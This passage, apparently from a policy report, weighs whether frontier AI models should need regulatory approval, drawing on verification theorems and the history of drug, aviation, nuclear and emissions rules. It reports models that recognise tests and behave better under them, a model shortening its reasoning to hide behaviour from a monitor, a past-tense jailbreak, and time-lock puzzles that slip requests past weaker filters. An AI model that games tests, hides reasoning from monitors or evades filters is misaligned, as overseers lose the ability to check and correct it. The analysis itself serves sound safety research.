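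An electricity grid is a promising case. A neural network might propose which power stations should run in the next hour. Engineers have good equations for the flow of electricity and can define an overload precisely, so the verifier could reject any plan that it couldn't prove would keep every line within its limits. Nobody would have to trust the network, so it could remain opaque. But if the world model contains no storms, a valid proof won't prevent a blackout when a storm brings down a line.

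Critics think this problem makes the plan unworkable for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as well as the model behind it does. Nobody has an adequate model of human biology or behaviour, and nobody could measure a body or a society in enough detail to use one. To prove that a chatbot's answer cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the verifier would need a model of the reader, the reader's laboratory and the organism.

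Supporters can answer that a world model may be deliberately pessimistic. Engineers planning a power grid can assume that any line may fail at any time and look for plans that survive it, without predicting what a storm will do. This works because the possible failures are few and engineers can list them. It does not work for a chatbot, because almost any chemistry lesson is dangerous under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions about the reader. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for general-purpose models but much weaker for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already understand.

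Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million to develop the tools through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. No developer has yet used the approach to justify releasing a frontier model.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Opponents of strict rules sometimes cite theorems instead of practical difficulties. A theorem would settle the matter if it proved that no one could ever give the required assurance, but the known theorems prove something narrower.

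*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. A perfect safety checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. If a harmful instruction were added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program would cause harm only if the original part finished. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect checker can exist.

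The proof shows that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. Someone can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 team did for some kinds of harm. The proof also allows for a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". A regulator who refused approval whenever it gave that answer would never approve a harmful program, but would also reject some harmless ones. The theorem is therefore no objection to Russell's rule, which accepts those rejections.

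*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters, programs that inspect requests before they reach a model. Companies want filters to use much less computing power than the model. An attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a forbidden request in a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a certain amount of computing to unscramble. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one. Given some standard assumptions from cryptography, there are models that no such filter can protect.

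This result is a serious warning to a developer whose safety case relies on filters with less computing power than the model. It doesn't apply to filters with as much computing power as the model, and it doesn't establish how often attackers would succeed against a commercial product. The developer could also train the model itself to refuse the request once it has solved the puzzle, though nobody can prove that this training will always work.

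The results on network verification concern how quickly a network can be checked. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Because each unit has two possible states, 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A fast method for any one of these problems would lead to fast methods for all of them, and whether one exists is the question of P versus NP.

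Stanovsky and colleagues use this result to argue that verifying a language model is mathematically intractable. Their example is a check that the model begins every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. The same paper by Katz and colleagues describes a tool that verified several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 units, for a prototype system to stop drones from colliding. The tool could discard most of the combinations in large groups instead of examining each one. Engineers can also avoid a hard case by changing the system. For example, a few lines of ordinary code that capitalise the first letter of each sentence would make the capital-letter property easy to prove. Code like this cannot make answers harmless, because nobody can define harm as precisely as a capital letter.

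### A hypothesis falls

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been one common reason for thinking that such problems must be very slow to solve. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether switches can be set on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Under the hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially, so that adding some fixed number of switches always doubles it. The AI's proof was machine-checked, and researchers published simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation.

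The hypothesis that verifying a network must take exponential time has been refuted, so arguments that relied on it no longer hold. The NP-completeness result still stands, and P versus NP is still open, so Stanovsky and colleagues' claim is no stronger or weaker than before. The theorem about perfect safety checkers does not depend on speed. The result about filters depends on cryptographic assumptions that the refutation does not directly overturn.

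Engineers still can't verify a large model. Growth that is "slower than exponential" can be very fast. If a problem with *n* switches took 2 to the power of *n*/log₂ *n* steps, for example, a million switches would take about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Translating a question about a frontier model into 3-SAT would require many billions of switches, because each small step in the network's arithmetic needs its own. And even if engineers could solve every NP-complete problem instantly, they could not check whether a model gives dangerous help until someone had formally defined dangerous help.

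### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network to work out how it produces its answers. If they succeeded completely, they would supply the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say is missing, and a regulator could then judge a model by how it works as well as by its record.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest, dropped a full explanation of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that this had proven difficult. The team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

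Even a partial understanding of a model's internal workings can improve other evidence about its safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This method helps researchers deal with models that recognise tests, because it doesn't depend on the model's output mentioning that it may be in one. The researchers could not be sure, though, that they had suppressed everything the model used to recognise a test.

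Better tools of this kind are becoming more urgent because the written chain of thought is getting less informative. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning, which sometimes hid its behaviour from a monitor that read only the reasoning. OpenAI wrote that if later models continued the trend, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

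When deception is rare, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity can be highly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that it catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, it would correctly flag 99, miss one and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about one flag in 100 would be real. At a billion answers a day, it would miss 1,000 deceptive answers daily. In practice, the 99% would be the most doubtful of these figures, because researchers can measure it only on deceptive answers they already know about, most of which they had to provoke themselves. Using such a monitor therefore does not free a developer from testing, since the monitor must be tested too.

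### What each claim can rest on

The table sorts claims a developer might make to a regulator. A claim is provable if a machine-checked proof can establish it under stated assumptions, and statistically boundable if sampling can put an upper limit on a rate. Evidence can make an "arguable only" claim more believable but can't provide a trustworthy number. The last group covers claims that nobody yet has a method for.

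| Claim | Best available support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An isolation program never lets an AI agent write outside its own folder | Provable | Faulty hardware, a wrong setup or a gap in the specification |
| A software library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size | Provable | Larger inputs and other kinds of fault |
| A network with a few hundred units obeys a simple numerical rule | Often provable | The methods do not extend to frontier models |
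| A chatbot fails seriously in fewer than 3 in a million ordinary conversations | Statistically boundable | Changes in use, and failures that the checker misses |
| A new model misbehaves less often than the old one on the same tasks | Statistically boundable | Other tasks, and models that recognise tests |
| Known attacks succeed no more often than a stated rate | Statistically boundable | New attacks |
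| A model gives novices no more help with a pathogen than a search engine does | Arguable only | Testers may not draw out everything the model can do |
| Safeguards will hold against determined attackers | Arguable only | The best attackers may be better than the testers |
| A model that recognises tests behaves equally well when it sees no sign of one | Arguable only, and weakly | Nobody can observe all of a model's reasons for behaving well |
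| A general-purpose model can never help anyone make a pathogen | Not yet supportable | No formal definition of help, and no way to verify a model of that size |
| The chance that a model causes human extinction is below one in 100 million a year | Not yet supportable | No record of such events, and no accepted theory of how likely they are |

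## Whether the comparison with engineered hazards holds

Supporters of prior approval concede that nobody can yet prove the most important safety claims about a frontier model, but reply that the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines have to show safety anyway. This reply assumes that governments regulate dangerous technologies this way by default, and that AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.

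### How prior approval began

American law treats six technologies very differently:

| Technology | Approval needed before use? | When it began | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes, to build and to run | 1954 | The end of a state monopoly that dated from the atomic bomb |
| Aircraft | Yes, for each design | 1926 | Crashes, and manufacturers who wanted public trust |
| Medicines | Yes | 1902 for vaccines and serums, 1938 for other new drugs | Contaminated serum that killed 13 children in St Louis, then the sulfanilamide deaths |
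| Cars | Not for crash safety, which makers certify themselves | No approval rule; federal safety standards date from a 1966 law | Rising road deaths and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* |
| Industrial chemicals | Yes, for new ones | Advance notice from 1976, an explicit decision from 2016 | PCBs and other long-lasting pollutants |
| General software | No, except in certain uses such as aircraft and medical devices | Never | Nothing so far |

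In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients already took as tablets. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it had none. The next year Congress required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

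Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, already a popular sedative in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back because the data were poor, and later because of reports of nerve damage. She had no evidence at the time that the drug harmed unborn children, but more than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities because of it, as Eguiluz and colleagues note. The FDA counted only 17 of them in the United States, where the firm had given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress replaced the 60-day rule with explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

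Thalidomide is probably the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market because the application was inadequate, without having to explain how the drug might cause harm. But the stricter law of 1962 may also have kept many new drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and blamed the law. His critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

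Aircraft makers themselves asked for regulation. In the early 1920s almost anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it, and the crashes frightened away passengers and investors. Manufacturers lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government began to certify designs, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The law that created the FAA reorganised this existing system of approval in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

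Power reactors needed approval from the start. The US government had developed the technology for weapons and kept it to itself until 1954, when it allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. No reactor accident prompted the requirement. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had called for regulation before a Senate committee on atomic energy, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Some officials feared too much regulation. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the atomic energy commissioners, warned that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (quoted by DailyAI).

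About 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by the time Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and the law still let manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal officials buy some models, test them and order a recall if they find a dangerous fault. European governments regulate nearly the same cars but approve each type before it goes on sale. Comparing road deaths doesn't show which rule is better, because deaths also depend on speed, alcohol and how far people drive.

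An approval rule can leave out most of what it is meant to regulate. When Congress required advance notice of new chemicals in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing ones stay on the market without requiring tests. An AI law that covered only future models would likewise let every model already in use stay on the market without requiring tests.

### A description or a norm

"By default" is wrong as a description of what governments do. In the United States, people can usually sell a product until a law stops them, and Congress has mostly waited for deaths before requiring approval. Lists like Stuart Russell's consist largely of strictly regulated industries, so they cannot show what governments normally do.

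The idea is easier to defend as a norm. With most products that need approval, the people at risk, such as airline passengers or patients taking a drug, cannot judge the danger for themselves, and one bad design can hurt many of them before anyone notices. Frontier models fit this pattern, but so do cars, and Americans have managed without requiring prior approval for those.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the opposite norm, that legal change for new technology should be "rare, modest, and general", because old problems such as fraud remain essentially the same in new settings. Premature rules may lock in early designs and stifle experiments. The history of medicines regulation gives this view some support, because legislators who waited for evidence learned which rule they needed.

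They learned it from about 100 deaths. Waiting for a disaster before making law is tolerable if the first disaster is small, but not if it could be an engineered pandemic. Supporters of early AI approval are therefore asking governments to act before a disaster, which governments have seldom done. They have to argue from what is different about AI at least as much as from precedent.

### Trials without a theory

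Russell himself accepts that AI differs from past technologies. In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) wrote that deep-learning systems "cannot be directly analyzed, specified, or audited against regulations" as those technologies could. They would still use the kind of expert agency that oversees aviation and nuclear power, but adapt it to AI.

The difference critics mention most is that AI lacks a causal theory of failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet measurable reliability limits. Computer scientists can't yet give robust figures of that kind for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier edition of the safety report, which compared today's understanding of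 AI to that of "growing brains or biological cells" rather than aeroplanes or power plants.

Medicines are a better comparison than either machine. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete explanation of how they cause unconsciousness. The FDA does not insist on one and relies instead on trials in which some patients take the drug and others do not. A regulator can therefore ask for different evidence when a theory is missing, and can still approve the product.

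Trials have a limit, however. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule puts its rate below one in 1,000. Among ten million later patients, that would still allow:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 cases

Regulators accept this uncertainty about drugs because doctors report new side effects and the maker can withdraw the drug. Regulators could not accept the same uncertainty about a model that might cause a pandemic. The lack of a theory makes approval much harder to earn where catastrophes are possible, because even nuclear engineers need a theory to assess accidents they have never seen. But the lack of a theory does not reduce the danger, so it does not weaken the case for requiring approval.

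A regulator can also be strict without asking for a probability. Touzet and colleagues describe the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Engineers have to supply measurements, test results and records of the materials. The programme does not accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. The Navy calls its standard "maximum reasonable assurance", but it can apply this standard only because engineers know what pressure the hull must bear.

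Touzet and colleagues compared submarines, nuclear power, aviation, finance and cybersecurity, and found that all five fields combine estimates of probability with fixed tests that a system must pass. They want the same combination for AI, but for the worst outcomes they also argue that the probability "must be zero" and that developers should prove it. The precedents do not support that demand. A reactor that passes its fixed tests can survive the accidents on a list, but other accidents are still possible.

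The contrast with engineered machines is also weaker than it seems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on safety science and describes safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, as the 737 MAX's software did. Safety engineers have always needed to know more than how each part works, though that knowledge helps them a great deal.

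### One product, a thousand uses

Reactors and airliners each have a narrow, known purpose, so a regulator can list the accidents that matter. Touzet and colleagues consider such a list unworkable for general-purpose models, because people use them in many settings and they can develop unexpected abilities.

Medicine again offers a partial answer. The FDA approves a drug for named conditions, but American doctors can legally prescribe it for others, and by one well-known estimate they do so in about a fifth of prescriptions. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for sorting emergency patients without approving it for legal advice. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses in much this way, and examining every step that leads to a harm as well as the AI system. For the biology model, one such step is the purchase of made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can screen.

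A model's generality is therefore a reason to examine it for faults that all its uses share, rather than to seek a single certificate covering everything it might do. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them at once. A hospital that buys such a product usually cannot find the fault, but the model's developer at least has the access needed to look for it.

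### Attackers and copies

Unlike drugs in trials, AI models have users who try to make them fail, and small tricks can work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Nuclear power plants also have to plan for attackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the size and equipment of the force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and at least once every three years a team of mock attackers tries to reach the plant's vital equipment. The owner does not have to design the plant to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against that is the government's job. An AI regulator could similarly limit the attacks that developers must guard against. Andrea Miotti's plan sets such a limit by suggesting that getting past a model's safeguards should cost an attacker more than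 $100,000.

When users may be hostile, evidence of safety comes from staged attacks rather than random samples, and it goes out of date sooner. A person who attacks a power station must go there and risk being shot, while someone who attacks a chatbot can try thousands of times from home and then publish the method. Touzet and colleagues note that cybersecurity has this problem too, since attackers adapt to new defences and models built on past attacks quickly go out of date. An approval based on last year's attacks should therefore expire.

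The case for approving a model before release depends in part on whether the company can fix it afterwards. The American system for cars works partly because manufacturers can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair every customer's version overnight, which weakens the case for a long check beforehand. But it cannot recall or repair copies that people have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once the parameters are public. This is the clearest case in which a difference between AI and older products strengthens the argument for prior approval.

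Making a model downloadable also affects what the regulator should ask for. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, so tests with the safeguards in place would reveal little. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. A regulator could ask what the developer removed, and then have specialists try to train the missing knowledge back in.

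Most downloadable models are not capable enough to need this treatment, which helps researchers and small companies. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to judge the others, by how much danger each release adds to what is already available. They warn that a series of small additions can amount to a large one.

### When the product recognises the test

Cars, like AI systems, can behave differently under inspection. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The United States requires approval of a car's emissions, and regulators had been certifying these diesels since the 2009 model year. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen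 admitted the deception in 2015.

European regulators responded by adding tests on real roads, and they kept requiring approval. AI regulators could also keep requiring it, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, or use evidence about its internal activity.

The AI problem is harder, though. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and knew what it did, so investigators could find documents and witnesses, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A car also emits the same gas every day, whereas a model that behaves well in tests might do serious harm only on rare occasions, which a sample of ordinary use would probably miss.

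A model's ability to recognise tests weakens any certificate that depends only on tests of behaviour, which removes some of the benefit of prior approval. If the model can also recognise monitoring, this ability undermines the alternative of releasing it and watching for trouble. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that firms could also report fraudulent test data or ignore the conditions of their approval, but still describes approval as a particularly promising way to regulate frontier AI.

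### How bad, and for how long

By 1938 nobody doubted that a badly made medicine could kill, but people who disagree about AI do not share even a rough idea of the worst realistic outcome. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI is moving into work that used to depend on human instinct, such as emergency response, for which society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate and has no accident record to derive one from. The paper calls for a structured public debate to set these rates, and says no major jurisdiction has held one.

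For some uses, a regulator can avoid the question by comparing a new system with whatever it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that developers often measure AI against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. If a hospital's nurses misjudge one emergency patient in 20, and a model misjudges one in 40 of the same patients without making worse mistakes, the hospital has a good reason to use the model. Regulators have no such comparison for the risk that a system escapes human control.

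This difference weakens the case for requiring approval for every frontier model more than any other. The harm from delay is fairly certain, while the size of the benefit depends on a danger that serious people estimate very differently. The difference does not settle the matter, because regulators require evidence partly to find out how dangerous a product is. The case for requiring approval should be only as strong as the evidence about each danger. It is stronger for help with biological weapons, where developers have released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out such help, than for dangers that nobody has yet found a way to test.

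Certifying a new airliner commonly takes five years or more, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target" because AI changes so quickly, and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

Regulators have dealt with fast-changing products before. Flu vaccines change almost every year, and manufacturers update the strains without repeating the full clinical trials. This works because scientists know the change is small and understand its likely effects. An AI developer would have to show the same about an update. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this will be difficult, because two variants of one underlying model gave nearly opposite results.

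Fast progress therefore weakens the case for a full review of every version and makes quick, repeated tests more useful. It also makes detailed laws go out of date sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that some rules sort models by the computing power used to train them, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A fixed limit on training compute, like the one Miotti and Anthony Aguirre propose, would not account for that improvement.

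### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Despite the many differences, researchers still use the nuclear comparison in several ways that do not depend on close similarity, Sophia Hatz found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work on AI and nuclear governance, and followed up the reference lists. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, examined a nuclear case in enough depth, and made recommendations.

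The 43 works fall into four problem areas. The first is how people initially tried to control a powerful new technology, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed. The second is rivalry between states, and the third is international institutions and treaties. Only the fourth concerns safety rules within a country, and it draws on the regulation of power plants, often alongside that of aviation, medicines and finance. Most of the literature on the "nuclear analogy" is therefore about weapons and has little bearing on whether a developer should prove a product safe.

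Hatz identifies three uses of the comparison beyond copying a policy. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1940s proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finally, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. Differences between the technologies can also be useful if they show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

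Hatz makes a persuasive case, but it helps supporters of prior approval less than they might hope, because they want to transfer a particular rule from one industry to another, and Hatz says that this use requires close similarity. The choice of works also favours the comparison, since an author who sees nothing to learn from nuclear history is unlikely to write a detailed study of its lessons. The works on domestic safety are rather optimistic about building on proven frameworks, but no country has yet tested most of their recommendations on AI.

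### Taking the comparison at its word

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that if people who make such comparisons believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, they should accept the kind of assurance that nuclear regulators demand. Khlaaf does not share that belief, and calls the extinction risk hypothetical and unproven.

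This argument is about consistency, so it works well against a chief executive who warns of catastrophe while asking for light rules, but not against someone like Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is largely imaginary. A signatory could also object that the statement mentioned nuclear war, and that governments reduce the danger of war through treaties and deterrence, not by licensing power stations. The objection is correct, but a company that believes its product could be as destructive as a war can still hardly ask for less scrutiny than the owner of a reactor receives.

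No developer could assure the safety of a general-purpose model today to the standard expected of nuclear plants. Some might manage it for a narrow system, so a company that took Khlaaf's challenge seriously would probably have to build narrower products or wait.

Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) draws a gentler lesson from nuclear power. It describes the big AI firms as hostages of one another, because one company's accident would damage them all, and offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. But American plant owners, who inspect one another through an industry body, also answer to their insurers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI firms that copied only the voluntary part would be relying on a system that has never had to work without that outside oversight.

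### Weapons control is a different model

When politicians and executives call for AI rules on the nuclear model, they often mean the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). RSIS notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the agency as a model in June 2023 and that the UN Secretary-General supported a similar watchdog for AI soon afterwards. The IAEA publishes safety standards for power plants but does not license them. It is best known for safeguards, in which inspectors account for material such as uranium to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert it from civilian sites to make weapons. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plant safety equipment, such as emergency pumps.

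Within weeks, several specialists rejected the IAEA as a model for regulating AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) stressed that nuclear technology and AI are very different. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) granted that IAEA safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but thought them a poor model for AI.

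AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has far more uses. None of its ingredients is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move advanced chips, competitors learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The article concedes that superintelligence might bring a sudden and lasting advantage, but calls superintelligence an unproven concept.

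These are strong arguments against expecting any agency to stop the spread of AI. They count against Russell's and Aguirre's plans to enforce limits through chips, although a control that works for only a few years could still give safety research more time. They are much weaker against a domestic rule that a company must show its product is safe before selling it. AI Frontiers recommends the FDA, which enforces such a rule for medicines, as one of the models to replace non-proliferation.

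## How claims that a rule cannot be met have been tested

Companies in other industries have often said that a safety or pollution rule was impossible to meet. Many of those rules took effect anyway, so one can check whether the companies were right. The legal weight of such claims has varied. Some American statutes have limited regulators to requiring what is feasible, some have not accepted infeasibility as an excuse, and others have allowed a delay if a company could prove it.

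### As far as feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to set limits on toxic materials so that work does not seriously damage anyone's health, but only "to the extent feasible". Senators insisted on such a qualification because they feared the law would otherwise require absolute safety. One of them, Peter Dominick, warned that an earlier draft could "close every business in this nation".

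In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. About one in 12 current and former cotton mill workers had its most disabling form. The industry sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable balance between costs and benefits. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" in the law to mean "capable of being done", and held that Congress had put workers' health above all other considerations except those that made protecting it unachievable. Under the American law, cost matters mainly if it threatens the industry's survival, whereas a British inspector applying ALARP would excuse a precaution whose cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

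The same word also kept OSHA from setting stricter limits. A union wanted a limit of 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, but OSHA rejected it as beyond the industry's technical ability. It chose 200 for yarn-making, although it expected about 13% of those workers to get at least a mild form of the disease at that level. For weaving it allowed 750, partly because controls might not work there "even with massive expenditures".

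An AI law with this wording would require developers to reduce risk as far as they can and then permit whatever risk was left. That is tolerable for a hazard like cotton dust, because regulators could estimate how many people would still fall ill. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the best available protection might not be nearly good enough.

### Possible or not

Congress was stricter about air pollution in the same year. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required each state to write a plan for meeting national health standards within three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to approve any plan that met eight conditions, none of which let it reject a plan as infeasible. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, said that people and industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

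Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired power stations around St Louis, asked the courts to overturn the EPA's approval of Missouri's air-pollution plan, saying it could not meet the plan's limits on sulphur dioxide. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. It held that Congress had meant claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to the EPA's decision. The justices acknowledged that a technology-forcing law carries risks, but said Congress had judged dirty air to be the greater danger. They added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, because a polluter can always shut down. Russell relies on the same point when he says a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should not deploy it.

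The company could not use infeasibility to overturn the plan for everyone, but it could still seek relief for itself. It could ask Missouri for more lenient treatment in the plan, or for a temporary exemption, which it had already received once. The governor could ask the EPA for up to two more years. If the EPA found a violation, it could order the company to comply within a reasonable time instead of prosecuting.

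Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but doubted that Congress would stand by the law if a city were about to lose its electricity. He was partly right. Many cities missed the deadline, and in 1977 Congress extended it to 1982, and to 1987 for some pollutants. *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, a study of that change, describes the original strategy as "all-or-nothing" because factories and power stations had to develop the technology or close.

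If a government refuses to consider claims that a rule cannot be met, it has to be willing to let the activity stop. That is much easier with an AI model nobody uses yet than with a city's power station or a chatbot that many businesses already depend on.

### A year's delay, with proof

Congress chose a middle course for cars. Manufacturers had to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models by 90% compared with 1970, which was far more than existing technology could achieve. Officials had lost patience with the industry. A cabinet secretary had testified in 1967 that emission control tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission-control equipment, and the case was settled.

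But the law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if a company proved that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that the industry had tried in good faith to meet the limits, that the delay was essential to the public interest, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not found that the technology was available.

The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) describes the first applications. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester asked for the extra year, and the EPA turned them down in May 1972. Besides considering the applicants' evidence, the EPA had subpoenaed companies that made pollution equipment and eight other vehicle makers, and so had results from 500 test cars. Only one car met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which the law required compliance.

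The EPA therefore had to predict how clean the cars would be at that mileage. It used a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. Suppose a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile when nearly new:

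with the EPA's factor, 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 grams

with the Academy's factor, 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 grams

The limit was 0.41 grams, so the car would pass by one calculation and fail badly by the other. The evidence on General Motors was even weaker. General Motors had done little testing with the best type of catalyst, so the EPA took the company's figures for cars without a catalyst and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work just as well on them.

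In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges divided the burden of proof according to who had the information. The carmakers had to produce their test results, because nobody else had them. Once those results showed that the cars failed, the EPA had to show that its method of predicting compliance was reliable. The agency could count on improvements during the two years before production started, but it could not rely on "crystal ball" speculation.

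The D.C. Circuit also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued the opposite, because the agency could correct a wrong refusal later by relaxing the limits but could not correct a wrong delay. But according to the Academy, a year's delay would add little pollution, because 1974 models were already much cleaner than older cars. Relaxing the limits at the last minute would penalise Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors and would already have paid for stricter equipment. And nobody believed that the government would really close an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

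In AI, the same reasoning would often favour the regulator. Wrongly excusing a developer from a rule about pathogens could do far more harm than a year of slightly dirtier air, so the developer should need stronger evidence to win a delay.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but he did not think judges should examine deterioration factors, which he admitted he did not understand. He would have let the companies and others question the EPA's methods before it decided. His approach would suit AI well, because experts disagree about how to test models, and questioning those tests openly would expose weak assumptions on both sides.

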